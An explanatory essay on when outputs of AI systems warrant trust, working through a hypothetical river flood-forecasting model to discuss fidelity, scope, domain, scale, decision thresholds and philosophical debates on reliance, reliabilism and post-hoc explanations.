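# When to trust an AI system's outputs: fidelity, scope and domain

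## What it means to trust an AI system's output

An AI system's output is what the system returns for a given input: a forecast, a risk score, a label on a medical scan, a paragraph of advice. People act on outputs because they take them to describe some part of the world, such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's lung. That part of the world is the output's *target*. Whether it is reasonable to act on an output depends on how the output relates to its target. Philosophers of science, statisticians and engineers have all studied parts of this question, often for models much older than modern AI.

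### How an output comes to be about something

Most current AI systems are trained models, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values called parameters. A training program runs the function on past cases with recorded answers, measures how far the function's answers are from the recorded ones, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers freeze the parameters, and the function then computes outputs from new inputs by arithmetic.

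In a hypothetical example, an engineering firm trains a model on ten years of rainfall records and gauge readings from forty rivers in hill country. For each river, the model takes in the past year's rainfall and tomorrow's rain forecast, and estimates tomorrow's average level at the gauge. A small town on one of the forty rivers buys the model, and the town's flood officer uses it to decide when to evacuate the street beside the water.

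The raw output might be 0.8. The firm's software converts it to metres, and the manual ties it to a gauge, a date and a zero point. The number needs both to become a claim about the river, namely that its level at the town gauge will average 2.4 metres tomorrow. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, call a rule of this kind a *key*, because it translates facts about a model into claims about its target. Keys can be far from obvious. To work out a ship's wave resistance from a scale model towed through a tank, a shipbuilder has to tow the model at a matching speed, slower than the ship's, and multiply the measured force by the ratio of the amounts of water the two hulls displace, not by the ratio of their lengths.

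A model *represents* a target when people use it to stand for that target and have a key for drawing claims about the target from it, even if those claims are false. Nguyen and Frigg point out that a barrel towed in place of a ship still represents the ship, though badly. The mathematics alone doesn't determine what a model represents, since the same exponential curve can describe a growing population or a nuclear chain reaction. Weisberg (2016) argues in *Modeling* that only the modeller's explicit assignment of parts of the model to parts of the world determines this.

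Users mostly cannot follow the arithmetic between a system's input and its output. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's standard definition of this *opacity*, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. The blog Crooked Timber (2026) emphasizes whether the person who must decide can survey the steps in time. Durán and Pozzi (2025) observe in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that nobody can stop a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of such arithmetic, midway through its computation and give a full account of its state. Opacity is relative to the person, though. The firm's engineers know more about the river model than the flood officer does, and with a free month she could learn more than she knows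 on the night of a storm.

### Trust, reliance, reliability and warrant

To *rely* on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) takes this definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, and it applies to ticket sellers, microwave doors and tides. The flood officer relies on the model when she leaves the street occupied because the output is 2.4 metres. She may do so despite having doubts, because she lacks a better source. *Reliability* is a property of the system, its capacity to do the intended job without failure, which engineers usually express as a probability over time. People often rely on things that are unreliable and don't use others that are reliable.

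*Warrant* is what makes it reasonable to believe an output or to act on it. It comes in degrees: two years of good forecasts for the town gauge give more of it than two weeks. It is also distinct from truth. The *Trust* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that trust can be justified, because it rests on good evidence, even where the trusted party turns out not to deserve it. An officer who had checked the model against years of readings had warrant on the one night it failed. A neighbour who got the level right from a horoscope had none. Humphreys's condition for knowledge from an instrument, which Durán also quotes, asks for both things at once: an accurate representation of the fact, and a reliable process that formed it. (Reliabilism is the view that such a process is what justifies the belief.)

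Trust is reliance plus a belief. Faulkner describes a predictive sense of trust in *Testimony and Trust*, in which trusting the ice means relying on it and believing that it will hold. For an AI output, the belief that matters is that relying on it is warranted.

Many philosophers think this account is too thin to describe trust. Following Annette Baier, they hold that betrayal is possible only where there is trust, so a broken alarm clock can disappoint someone who relied on it but cannot betray them. On that view, trust is reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. Software has neither, so Ryan and Hatherley conclude that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Durán and Pozzi set out several replies. Nickel argues that a doctor who gives an AI system some of her own discretion thereby trusts its developers through it. Sutrop argues that the trust goes to the people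 and institutions behind the system and never to the system itself. Ferrario drops the extra factor and treats trust as a measure of how efficiently someone relies, so a user who needs less monitoring to get the same good result has more trust. The main disagreement is over whether trust requires a party who could owe the trusting person something. That matters for blame, and Joanna Bryson worries that talk of trustworthy machines will help companies escape it. It matters much less to the flood officer's decision, because both sides agree that she relies on the model and both still have to ask whether she should.

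### Four ways for the river model to fail

An output's *scope* is which questions about the target it is meant to answer, and in how much detail. Weisberg uses the term for the parts of a model that its users should take seriously. The river model predicts only the day's average level at a gauge, to within about ten centimetres. If the screen shows 3.247 metres, the last two digits are a by-product of the arithmetic and fall outside the output's scope.

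Suppose the output is 3.2 metres and the river tops its bank at 3.0. The officer subtracts and announces twenty centimetres of water in the street. But the street lies a metre lower than the bank, and the water there is waist-deep. The gauge did read 3.2, so the model was right, but the officer mistook a gauge reading for a flood depth. Fahlquist and Hopkins (2021), in *Why we use gage height*, explain that the US Geological Survey (USGS) measures height from a fixed reference point, generally beneath the streambed, because beds erode and silt up, so the reading isn't the river's depth either. Working out the flooding from a gauge reading takes further information, which has errors of its own. The US National Weather Service defines a flood stage for many gauges, the level at which overflow starts to do damage, and separate maps show what lies under water at a given reading. Past records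 can also be used. In an example from the USGS page *What does the term "stream stage" mean?*, they link a stage of 21 feet to water in the basements along the river.

The most obvious way an output can fail is by being wrong, as when the river model outputs 2.4 metres and the gauge reads 3.2. *Fidelity* is how closely the outputs match the target in the respects that matter for the use, and here it is poor. The definition includes the use because how much an error matters depends on it. Nguyen and Frigg note that a margin of five millimetres is excellent in an architect's model but far too large in a model of a molecule. A model has *adequacy for purpose* when it is good enough for a stated use. For example, an error of eighty centimetres in the river model does not matter to the flood officer in a dry August.

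Hydrologists often sum up fidelity in a score called the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared departures of the observations from their own average)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that does no better than always predicting the average of the record scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Now people in the next valley borrow the model. Their river is fed by snowmelt, unlike any of the forty rivers in the training data. The model's parameters fit places where rain raises the water within a day or so, but here the snow lies for weeks and then melts in warm, clear weather. This river is outside the model's *domain*, the range of cases and conditions for which there is evidence that the fidelity holds.

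Real models lose accuracy in the same way. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models, kept whole clusters of river basins out of training and then tested on them. One of the models was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. It scored an NSE of 0.674 on basins with gauge records and 0.484 on the basins it had never seen. A variant that treats the fixed traits of each basin separately, the EA-LSTM, scored 0.633 and 0.529. So the better model on familiar rivers was the worse one on unfamiliar rivers, and a buyer who chose by the familiar score would have chosen wrongly for the next valley. (These models predict flow, the volume of water passing per second, where the invented one predicts level. USGS converts level to flow with a relation specific to each site.)

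*Scale* is the resolution, task length or number of uses at which people rely on outputs. For the river model, the relevant scale is time resolution, because a daily average can hide a peak that lasts a few hours. Suppose the river stands at 2.0 metres for twenty hours, and a cloudburst then holds it at 3.8 metres for four. The day's average is (20 × 2.0 + 4 × 3.8) ÷ 24 = 2.3 metres, and the model returns exactly that for the right gauge. The officer reads 2.3 metres as the highest level to expect, and the street floods when the river reaches 3.8.

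*Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Modeling for Hourly Streamflow Prediction and Assimilation* (2025) stresses that flash floods rise and subside within hours, and that the damaging hourly peak can be substantially higher than the daily average. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models* (2026) measured the effect of the officer's mistake. It repeated each value from a daily model across all 24 hours and compared the result with an hourly model from the same family. For flood peaks above a set size, the hourly model's median percentage error was 36–42% lower.

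### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose the firm advertises its model with an NSE of 0.75. The firm computed that score by comparing the model's output with gauge readings, so the score doesn't depend on how the officer interprets the output. The officer would not know the depth of the water in the street even if the score were a perfect 1.

The NSE figure measures fidelity, but it combines many kinds of error into one number. Because NSE squares the errors, it can be overly sensitive to high flows and underrepresent low ones, as *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) points out. Errors can also offset one another. The LSTM in *EvoBench* looks merely average on arid basins, and a finer breakdown traced this to two opposite errors that cancel in the score.

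The choice of summary statistic also matters. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) tested predictions at 892 river stations, each with a model that had not been trained on that station. On R², a common measure of fit, the median station scored 0.581, but the mean was only 0.316 because some stations did very badly. On F1, which combines the share of real floods that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are real, the mean was 0.185 out of 1. The paper describes this as good flood detection, and the low score is partly understandable because the test includes floods so rare that they occur about once in 500 years on a given river. A flood officer might still find the score too low, because if misses and false alarms were equally common, it would mean catching fewer than one flood in five.

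As for domain, the score describes only the rivers in the test. Nobody could have worked out the LSTM's score of 0.484 from its score of 0.674.

Accuracy at one timescale also doesn't guarantee accuracy at another. *Rainfall-Runoff Prediction at Multiple Timescales with a Single Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2020) scored daily and hourly predictions separately across 516 basins. Its network had a median NSE of 0.762 for daily predictions and 0.752 for hourly ones, so the daily score would have been a fair guide to the hourly one. The US National Water Model, which simulates the physical processes, fell from 0.636 to 0.559, a drop that the daily score alone would not have revealed.

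### The order of the questions

A careful user first establishes what the output is for and how much error is acceptable for that use. The street floods at 3.0 metres, so on most days the officer can tolerate an error of ten centimetres but not one of eighty. Next she asks what the output represents. This question comes before accuracy because, as Nguyen and Frigg point out, asking whether a representation is accurate presupposes that it represents something. It is also practical to ask this first, because reading the manual and phoning whoever runs the gauge takes an afternoon and may show that the output represents something other than what she needs to know.

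She checks fidelity next. Domain is the range over which measured fidelity holds, so she needs that measurement before she can ask whether it extends to the next valley. Then she compares her river and the coming storm with the cases in the test. She considers scale last, and often has to go back a step when she does. If her gauge records every fifteen minutes, as USGS gauges typically do, she already has the readings to test hourly peaks and has to measure fidelity again with them.

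## Stating the claim, the use and the error that can be tolerated

Before testing the river model, the flood officer should write down what she wants to rely on it for. The statement has five parts:

- Quantity: the highest level at the town gauge between one midnight and the next.
- Population: nights for which the weather service forecasts heavy rain in the hills.
- Conditions: the duty officer runs the model at six in the evening on the latest rain forecast.
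- Decision: whether to clear the street beside the river.
- Largest acceptable error: the output is no more than 30 centimetres below the level that the gauge goes on to record.

The error limit depends on the decision. The river tops its bank at 3.0 metres, and the officer plans to clear the street whenever the output is 2.7 metres or more. If the output is up to 30 centimetres too low, she will still clear the street when there is a flood. If it is too high, the residents may spend a needless night in the school hall, so she can tolerate larger errors in that direction.

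Writing the statement already rules out the model as sold, because the model estimates the day's average level and she needs the highest. Suppose she instead considers another version from the firm that estimates the highest hourly level.

She should fix the error limit before she sees any test results, since afterwards she would be tempted to pick one that the model passes. As Parker (2020) notes in *Model Evaluation*, some engineers do this even for the separate parts of a simulation, for instance by requiring a result to lie within 5% of the observed value. (Regulators ask for a similar statement under the name "context of use".)

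### Adequacy for purpose

Parker thinks scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than try to confirm the model itself. Modellers usually know that some of their assumptions are false, because they have simplified deliberately, so it makes little sense to test whether the whole model is true. Scientists also often say that observations confirm a model when its results fit them, which encourages people to trust its other results, including ones that the simplifications have made inaccurate.

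Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. For example, a climate model is adequate in this sense if a scientist uses it to conclude correctly that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, even if her method would often mislead her about other changes in the climate. A model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will pass a hazardous level at certain places within 48 hours. The flood officer won't find out until the next morning whether the model was adequate in the single instance, so the evening before she needs evidence about whether it is adequate for that type of use.

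Adequacy in either sense depends on the combination of target, user, method, circumstances and goal. A very accurate set of equations can be too complicated to give people the explanation they wanted. A delicate physical model can stop working because the building shakes. A simplification inside a computer model can magnify the errors from one way of estimating the starting conditions, even though the model would predict well from better estimates. The river model could fail like this if the officer ran it on a coarser rain forecast than the firm used in its tests, even if the river and the model hadn't changed.

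Parker discusses a model that Haasnoot and colleagues built to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of this century. They had to explore many policies within a five-year programme, so the model had to be fast. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, add that the team accepted some inaccuracy in exchange for speed, provided that it was too small to matter to the decision. One of the team's checks was whether the model put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins. For ranking policies, this check is much more useful than an average error in centimetres.

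Evaluators can measure representational accuracy, a model's match with its target, one aspect at a time, but they often can't measure adequacy this way. An error in one part of a model may cancel an error in another, or a later step may remove it, as when forecasters correct a weather model's output for known biases. So a model that predicts the river well doesn't necessarily have the soil moisture right, because errors in soil moisture and snowmelt may offset each other. An adequate model may also do worse after a small change in how it is used, such as starting the forecast from fewer measurements, whereas an accurate representation should match good observations wherever anyone tests it.

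Joel Katzav raises one of the four objections that Parker considers. He doubts that her approach is usable, because evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a model is adequate. For example, nobody can say with much confidence whether climate models predict long-term changes to within a stated margin. He would instead ask whether their results are "real possibilities", roughly things that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker answers that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to check, and she recommends falling back on easier purposes in general. This seems right, but an easier purpose supports fewer decisions. If the officer can establish only that the model picks out nights when a flood is possible, she can use it to decide when to post a watcher on the bridge, but not to decide that the street is safe.

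Another worry is that scientists sometimes want an accurate representation for its own sake. Parker sees no reason why that cannot count as a purpose. She also allows evaluators to measure accuracy first and work out later what the model is good for.

On Parker's view, an excellent model can be inadequate for a particular use because its user was careless or its input data were poor. This can seem unfair, but the verdict applies only to that use, and people who are stuck with imperfect methods still want to know whether they will succeed with them. Her view does not imply that the model is what should be fixed.

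The last objection is that practical constraints will fade as computers improve, so that only a model's match with its target will matter. Parker agrees that high-fidelity models are desirable for many purposes, but replies that human cognitive limits may persist, and that in today's science a model with the wrong practical features can stop the work just as an inaccurate one can. The objection still has some force for a buyer who doesn't yet know all the uses a model will have, since an accurate model is more likely to suit an unplanned purpose.

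### How probable a correct output has to be

Parker requires only that success be "very likely", and says that how likely it must be depends partly on how much the purpose matters. A short calculation gives a number for the required probability.

Suppose the output is 2.4 metres and the officer is deciding whether to rely on it by leaving the street occupied. In the simplest version there are two possibilities. Either the output is correct and the street stays dry, or it is wrong and the street floods with people at home. Let *p* be the probability that it is correct. Let *G* be what she gains by relying on a correct output, compared with not relying on it, and *L* what she loses by relying on a wrong one. Not relying has a value of zero, so relying is better on average when

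*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0

which rearranges to

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

If she doesn't rely on the output, she clears the street to be safe. *G* is then the loss from a needless evacuation, which we can count as one unit. Suppose a flood with people at home would be 19 units worse than a flood after the street was cleared. The threshold is then 19 ÷ (19 + 1), or 95%.

| Loss if wrong, when the gain if right is 1 | Probability needed |
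|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

Now a care home opens on the street, and the loss rises to 99 units. If the probability of a correct output is 97%, the officer can no longer rely on the model, although the model hasn't changed. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*, and a rough estimate of that ratio is often enough. If she knows only that the loss is between 10 and 40 units, the threshold lies between 91% and 98%.

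Her statement names a population because the probability has to be the one for nights like this. Suppose the model has been right on 970 of 1,000 nights, and all 30 misses were among the 60 nights of heavy rain. It has been right 97% of the time overall but only half the time on the nights she cares about.

Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, apply the same rule to language models, AI systems trained to predict text and then to answer questions. They set *G* at 1 and note that *L* depends on the context, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but with *L* set at 3 or 9, all four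 would still have scored higher by declining every question.

Small models do worse at following the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording of the offer and hardly at all to the number, so a user has to apply the threshold herself, using a probability based on comparable cases. When Moon worked out the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and used them on a harder set, applying the 75% threshold outside the model did worse than declining every question.

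### Unequal errors and the option of checking

The rule treats all wrong outputs as equally bad. In the street, an output that is 40 centimetres too low might mean wet cellars, and one that is 150 centimetres too low might mean deaths. Suppose the output has a 96% chance of being good enough, a 3% chance of being slightly wrong, with a loss of 5 units, and a 1% chance of being badly wrong, with a loss of 500. The expected loss is 0.03 × 5 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.15 units, against an expected gain of 0.96, so she shouldn't rely on it. The formula still works if *L* is the average loss among wrong outputs, here about 129 units, which puts the threshold at 99.2%. To find that average, she needs more than a hit rate; she has to know how large the errors are and how often each size occurs.

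The rule also assumes that the officer must either rely on the output or ignore it, but often she can check it first, say by sending someone to read a gauge upstream. If a check has a burden of *c* and always reveals whether the output is correct, then checking is worth *p* × *G* − *c* on average. That is better than ignoring the output when *p* is above *c* ÷ *G*, and better than relying on it unchecked when *p* is below 1 − *c* ÷ *L*. With a gain of 1, a loss of 19 and a burden of 0.1, she should check whenever the probability is between 10% and about 99.5%. She should therefore still send someone to the gauge when the output has a 97% chance of being correct, even though that is above the 95% threshold. If the burden reaches 0.95 units, the two limits meet at 95% and checking is no longer worthwhile at any probability.

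Medicine has used two limits of this kind for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived one probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and another above which she should treat without testing. The formulas account for the test's errors and its risks to the patient, both of which narrow the range of probabilities where testing is worthwhile.

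### Whether stakes affect belief or only action

When the care home opened, the officer needed better evidence before she could decide not to evacuate the street. Philosophers disagree about whether she also needed better evidence to *know* that the river would stay low.

Fantl and McGrath (2014), in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, argue that whether someone knows something can depend on what is at stake, a view philosophers call *pragmatic encroachment*. They start from William Clifford's story of a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. They add a visitor to a nautical museum who reads on a placard that an old ship is still seaworthy. They say that the visitor knows it is, but that a shipowner with only the same placard to go on would not, because he could not justifiably risk hundreds of lives on it.

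Their argument has four steps:

1. If you know something, it is well enough supported to be a reason for believing some of what it suggests, such as that the ship will return safely.
2. It is then well enough supported to be a reason for believing anything else it suggests, including that an inspection would waste money.
3. It is then also well enough supported to be a reason for acting, here for skipping the inspection.
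4. A claim that is well enough supported to be a reason for an action is well enough supported to justify the action.

So if the shipowner has too little evidence to justify skipping the inspection, he doesn't know that the ship is seaworthy. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. In its defence, Fantl and McGrath point out how absurd it sounds to weigh the fact that the ship is seaworthy against the serious risk that it isn't. They add that even if someone rejects the first step, the other three still imply that stakes affect which reasons for belief a person has.

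Baron Reed replies in *Practical Matters Do Not Affect Whether You Know*, printed alongside their essay, that stakes affect what it is rational to do but not whether someone knows. In one of his cases, a psychologist will give him a jelly bean if he correctly names the year Julius Caesar was born and a horrible electric shock if he gets it wrong. He remembers that it was 100 BC and sensibly doesn't answer, but it seems natural to say that he knows the answer. Then he plays a second game at the same time, with $1,000 for a correct answer and a slap on the wrist for a wrong one. He should answer in the second game and not in the first. If knowing required being able to act on the answer, he would both know and not know it at once. Reed agrees that nobody does the absurd weighing, and explains that people stop using a claim as a reason when they start to worry that it is false. On his view,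 knowledge comes in degrees, and high stakes call for a higher degree.

Reed's two games are hard to answer without making knowledge relative to each decision, and he thinks knowledge would then be difficult to rely on. Part of the disagreement may also come from the word "stakes". Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, distinguishes event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes, and says the notion has had little detailed discussion. The threshold's *L* and *G* are about action, so the threshold holds whichever side is right.

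The same dispute arose in the philosophy of science in the 1950s. Lusk and Elliott recount Richard Rudner's argument that a scientist needs more evidence to accept that a batch of buckles is sound if a mistake would be more serious, as it would be for seat belts compared with trouser belts. Richard Jeffrey objected that a single verdict on a polio vaccine can't suit both a doctor with a child to inoculate and a vet with a monkey. Lusk and Elliott propose writing the purpose into the claim. "The sample is good enough evidence for trouser belts" and "the sample is good enough evidence for seat belts" are different claims, and one person can reasonably accept the first and reject the second. They concede that critics will raise Rudner's point again about the new claims, and suggest that the claim could also state the required probability. The officer would add "with a probability of at least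 99%" to her statement. Somebody would still have to decide how much testing is enough to accept that figure, so this doesn't quite settle Rudner's question.

If the firm tells the officer that its model is accurate enough, it has already applied a threshold, perhaps one that suits a street with no care home. She would do better to ask how often the outputs were within 30 centimetres on nights of heavy rain, and then apply her own threshold.

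## Choosing the grounds for trust: understanding, track record or checking

The flood officer has a threshold, and now she needs a reason to think that tonight's output meets it. She could find out how the model arrived at the output (understanding), find out how often the model has been right on nights like this one (track record), or compare the output with something else she trusts, such as an upstream gauge reading (checking). These grounds differ in what they require of her and in how they can fail.

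### Understanding how the output came about

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes the view that understanding is what justifies belief. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown the path through the algorithm that led to it and she has reason to think that path is the real one. One of his examples is BenevolentAI, a system that links diseases, genes and drugs in a large graph. A team used it to look for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19, and it returned baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The graph showed that baricitinib acts on a protein that helps the virus enter cells and also on proteins that carry immune signals, whereas some rival drugs act only on the entry protein. A pharmacologist could compare each of these links with published biology before any Covid patient had taken the drug. Understanding is most valuable in cases like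 this, because it can support a system's first output, before there is a track record.

Most models have nothing like that graph. Humphreys imagined slowing a computation down until a person could examine every step. That would make it transparent, but people use computers for these problems because they need the speed, so he concluded that computational science has to stop insisting on transparency. Developers often use post-hoc explanations instead, in which a second program estimates what drove the first one's output. One such program, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. If the complex model predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

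Explanations of this kind are good at exposing mistakes. In a well-known case, one showed that a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background. They are a much weaker reason to believe an output. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a reliable model matches the world's outcomes and a faithful explanation matches the model, but neither fact shows that the model works the way the world does. Improving the explanation doesn't help, because even a complete account of a network's internal circuits describes only the network.

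Suppose an explanation shows that the river model raises its output whenever the rainfall record has gaps. The explanation could be perfectly faithful and the model very accurate, because storms knock out rain gauges. But the gaps don't make the river rise, and the model will get worse if the county installs sturdier gauges. To find out what does make the river rise, a scientist needs other evidence, such as established theory or experiments on the river. Oh and Jin accept that prediction is different, and that someone can reasonably believe a reliable model's output without knowing why it is right. The officer only wants to predict the river's level, so she may not need understanding at all.

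### Knowing that the process is usually right

A track record gives her the probability that outputs like this one are correct, which is what she needs to apply the threshold, and she can use it without knowing any hydrology. It requires data from a large number of past nights of heavy rain, including the outputs and the levels that followed. Durán defends this ground for trust under the name *computational reliabilism*. He defines a person as justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, where a reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time.

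He means a tendency and not just a tally. A model can be right ten nights running by luck, so what matters is whether it would usually be right over a suitable range of cases (which range is suitable is a problem in its own right). Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán looks for *reliability indicators*, facts about how people specified, coded, tested and used the system that give some reason to think it has the tendency. He sorts them into three types:

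- Technical performance includes accuracy on test data, robustness, and whether similar methods have worked before. The history of failures counts too. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing, and it had cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism.
- Scientific practice covers whether the concepts and theories in the system agree with what the relevant field knows, and whether people with the right expertise chose the data and settings.
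- Social construction of reliability covers what happens when other people get hold of the system: debate, replication, clinical trials, and acceptance or rejection by the communities it affects.

Durán's cautionary example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photos, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán treats this as 95% of faces classified correctly, but it is the chance that the network ranks a random photo from one group above a random photo from the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán holds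 that nobody is justified in believing its outputs, even though it does well on technical indicators. In his view it fails on scientific indicators, because nothing in it connects to what psychologists, economists or lawyers know about crime.

Durán also thinks that people who relied on transparency would have trusted this network. That seems unfair to transparency, because anyone who learned that the network was measuring the curve of people's mouths would have had good reason to distrust it. Durán allows in a footnote that a defender of explanations could argue along these lines.

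A harder problem for his view is that indicators can conflict, and he admits he has no complete answer about how to rank or weigh them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses the view in connection with telescope images and treats how to evaluate an opaque method's performance as a separate question. So computational reliabilism explains why a good record would justify the officer's belief, but she still has to work out whether this model's record is good.

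### Rare but egregious errors

Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that we should stop regarding a system as reliable if it makes a bad enough error, even one so rare that it leaves the success rate unchanged. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to convert a velocity into a number format too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, so its overall success rate was still excellent after the failure.

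Durán accepts in his 2025 reply that this is a serious challenge, and sets out four conditions for keeping, suspending or changing a verdict of reliability. If an error looks like a fluke, the user should run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic, and if it doesn't, she may just have had bad luck. If circumstances have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, she should suspend her verdict until the old conditions return or the developers adapt the system. If a better indicator becomes available and would undermine her belief, she has to adopt it, as users of the criminal-faces network should have adopted one that ties its categories to theories of crime. Finally, an indicator may have been missing, and then other people have to find the gap through scrutiny and debate. For example, NarxCare,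 a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name.

The rerun test is the weakest of these. A model with frozen parameters usually returns the same output for the same input, so almost any error will look systematic. Where the software adds randomness, as most language models do when they choose words, a rerun can wrongly clear the system. Suppose it makes a dangerous error on 1% of runs. The error will probably disappear on the second run, yet if 1,000 people ask the same question, about ten will get it. The other conditions are more sensible, but they mostly help after someone has found an error, when it is easy to name masks or pets' prescriptions as the cause. Durán says that his conditions probably won't cover every case, and he worries that Humphreys is asking for more than any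 theory of justification can provide.

Suppose two river models have each been wrong on 20 of 1,000 nights of heavy rain. Model A's output was 30 to 60 centimetres too low each time. Model B made 19 errors like that, but on the other night, when the river was over its bank, it gave a level of 0.4 metres, which is lower than the river has ever been. Is B less trustworthy than A, even though their error rates are equal?

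A larger error may not do more harm. An officer who looks out of the window will ignore an output of 0.4 metres during a flood, but she might well act on one that is 50 centimetres too low. If an error does do more harm, her threshold already reflects that through *L*.

But an absurd error is also evidence about the process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can be in one of two states. A sound model has learned how rain gets into rivers, and makes an absurd error once in 100,000 nights. A brittle model has learned something that merely tends to accompany high water, and makes one every 500 nights. The officer starts out 95% sure that B is sound. The chance of exactly one absurd error in 1,000 nights is about 1% for a sound model and 27% for a brittle one, so by Bayes' rule the probability that B is brittle is now

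(0.05 × 0.27) ÷ (0.05 × 0.27 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 59%

That is up from 5%, although the error barely changed the success rate. Model A's lack of absurd errors lowers the probability that it is brittle to under 1%. Brittleness matters because she can infer little from a brittle model's record about how it will handle a kind of storm that is new to it. But if good engineering and long scrutiny had made her 99.9% sure at the start that B wasn't brittle, the same error would leave only about a 3% probability that it was.

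So Humphreys seems right that a rare error can matter far more than its frequency suggests, but wrong if he thinks one such error is always enough reason to withdraw trust. How much it matters depends on what else supports the system, and Durán's indicators are a reasonable list of what to look at.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

People rely on many things they don't understand, such as thermometers and doctors. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that what justifies this reliance doesn't justify relying on AI. He also argues that accuracy on test data isn't enough by itself. Many versions of a model can do equally well on a test but behave quite differently in use, and in many fields unusual events are common enough that no test includes more than a fraction of them.

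He divides instruments into two kinds. A Geiger counter is *physically mediated*. Radiation passing through the gas in its tube knocks electrons loose, and these free more electrons, so a charge forms. A user can rely on this kind of instrument without knowing the theory. Seventeenth-century astronomers relied on lenses whose magnification they couldn't explain, and people used mercury thermometers because they had observed that mercury expands with heat. Once users have established the conditions under which such an instrument works, physics keeps it working. A trained model has no such physical link to its target. The computer's circuits obey physical laws, but the output depends on the function the model learned, and no law of nature keeps that function matching the river.

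Computer simulations are *theoretically mediated*. Scientists trust them because they know which equations the program solves and when the solution method is sound, and in principle they could do the calculations by hand. They also know what arithmetic a trained model performs, but not what general rules, if any, that arithmetic carries out, so they can't say where those rules should stop working.

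Trust in experts is justified by reasons. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and reviewers passed the proof, but that is acceptable only because someone along the chain has followed the proof. Even if a model has reasons for its outputs, as Duede is willing to suppose, nobody can inspect them. Post-hoc explanations estimate how an output would change if the input changed, but we don't judge a colleague's argument by guessing how she would have answered a different question.

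Duede still thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on these models, and concludes that the justification must be of a new kind. He says little about what it is, except to point to research that studies models by observation and experiment. His contrast with instruments is the most useful part for the officer. She can use a thermometer tested years ago in another country because mercury behaves the same way everywhere, but she has no comparable reason to expect the river model to do so.

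### The comparison with drugs

A trained model may resemble a drug. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that much medical knowledge associates treatments with results, has little theory behind it, and leaves the mechanism unclear. Machine learning has the same three features, and doctors cope with them in medicine by testing treatments. Explanations have sometimes been less reliable than tests. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer recurs, until trials showed that the theory was false.

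Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, use the comparison to explain what warrants trust. Drug development, they argue, produces information as much as a molecule. Researchers vary the dose, the timing, the patients and the outcome they measure. By dropping combinations that don't work and pursuing promising ones, they find the limits outside which the drug stops being useful. This staged process warrants a doctor's prescribing the drug, even if nobody knows what the molecule does in the body.

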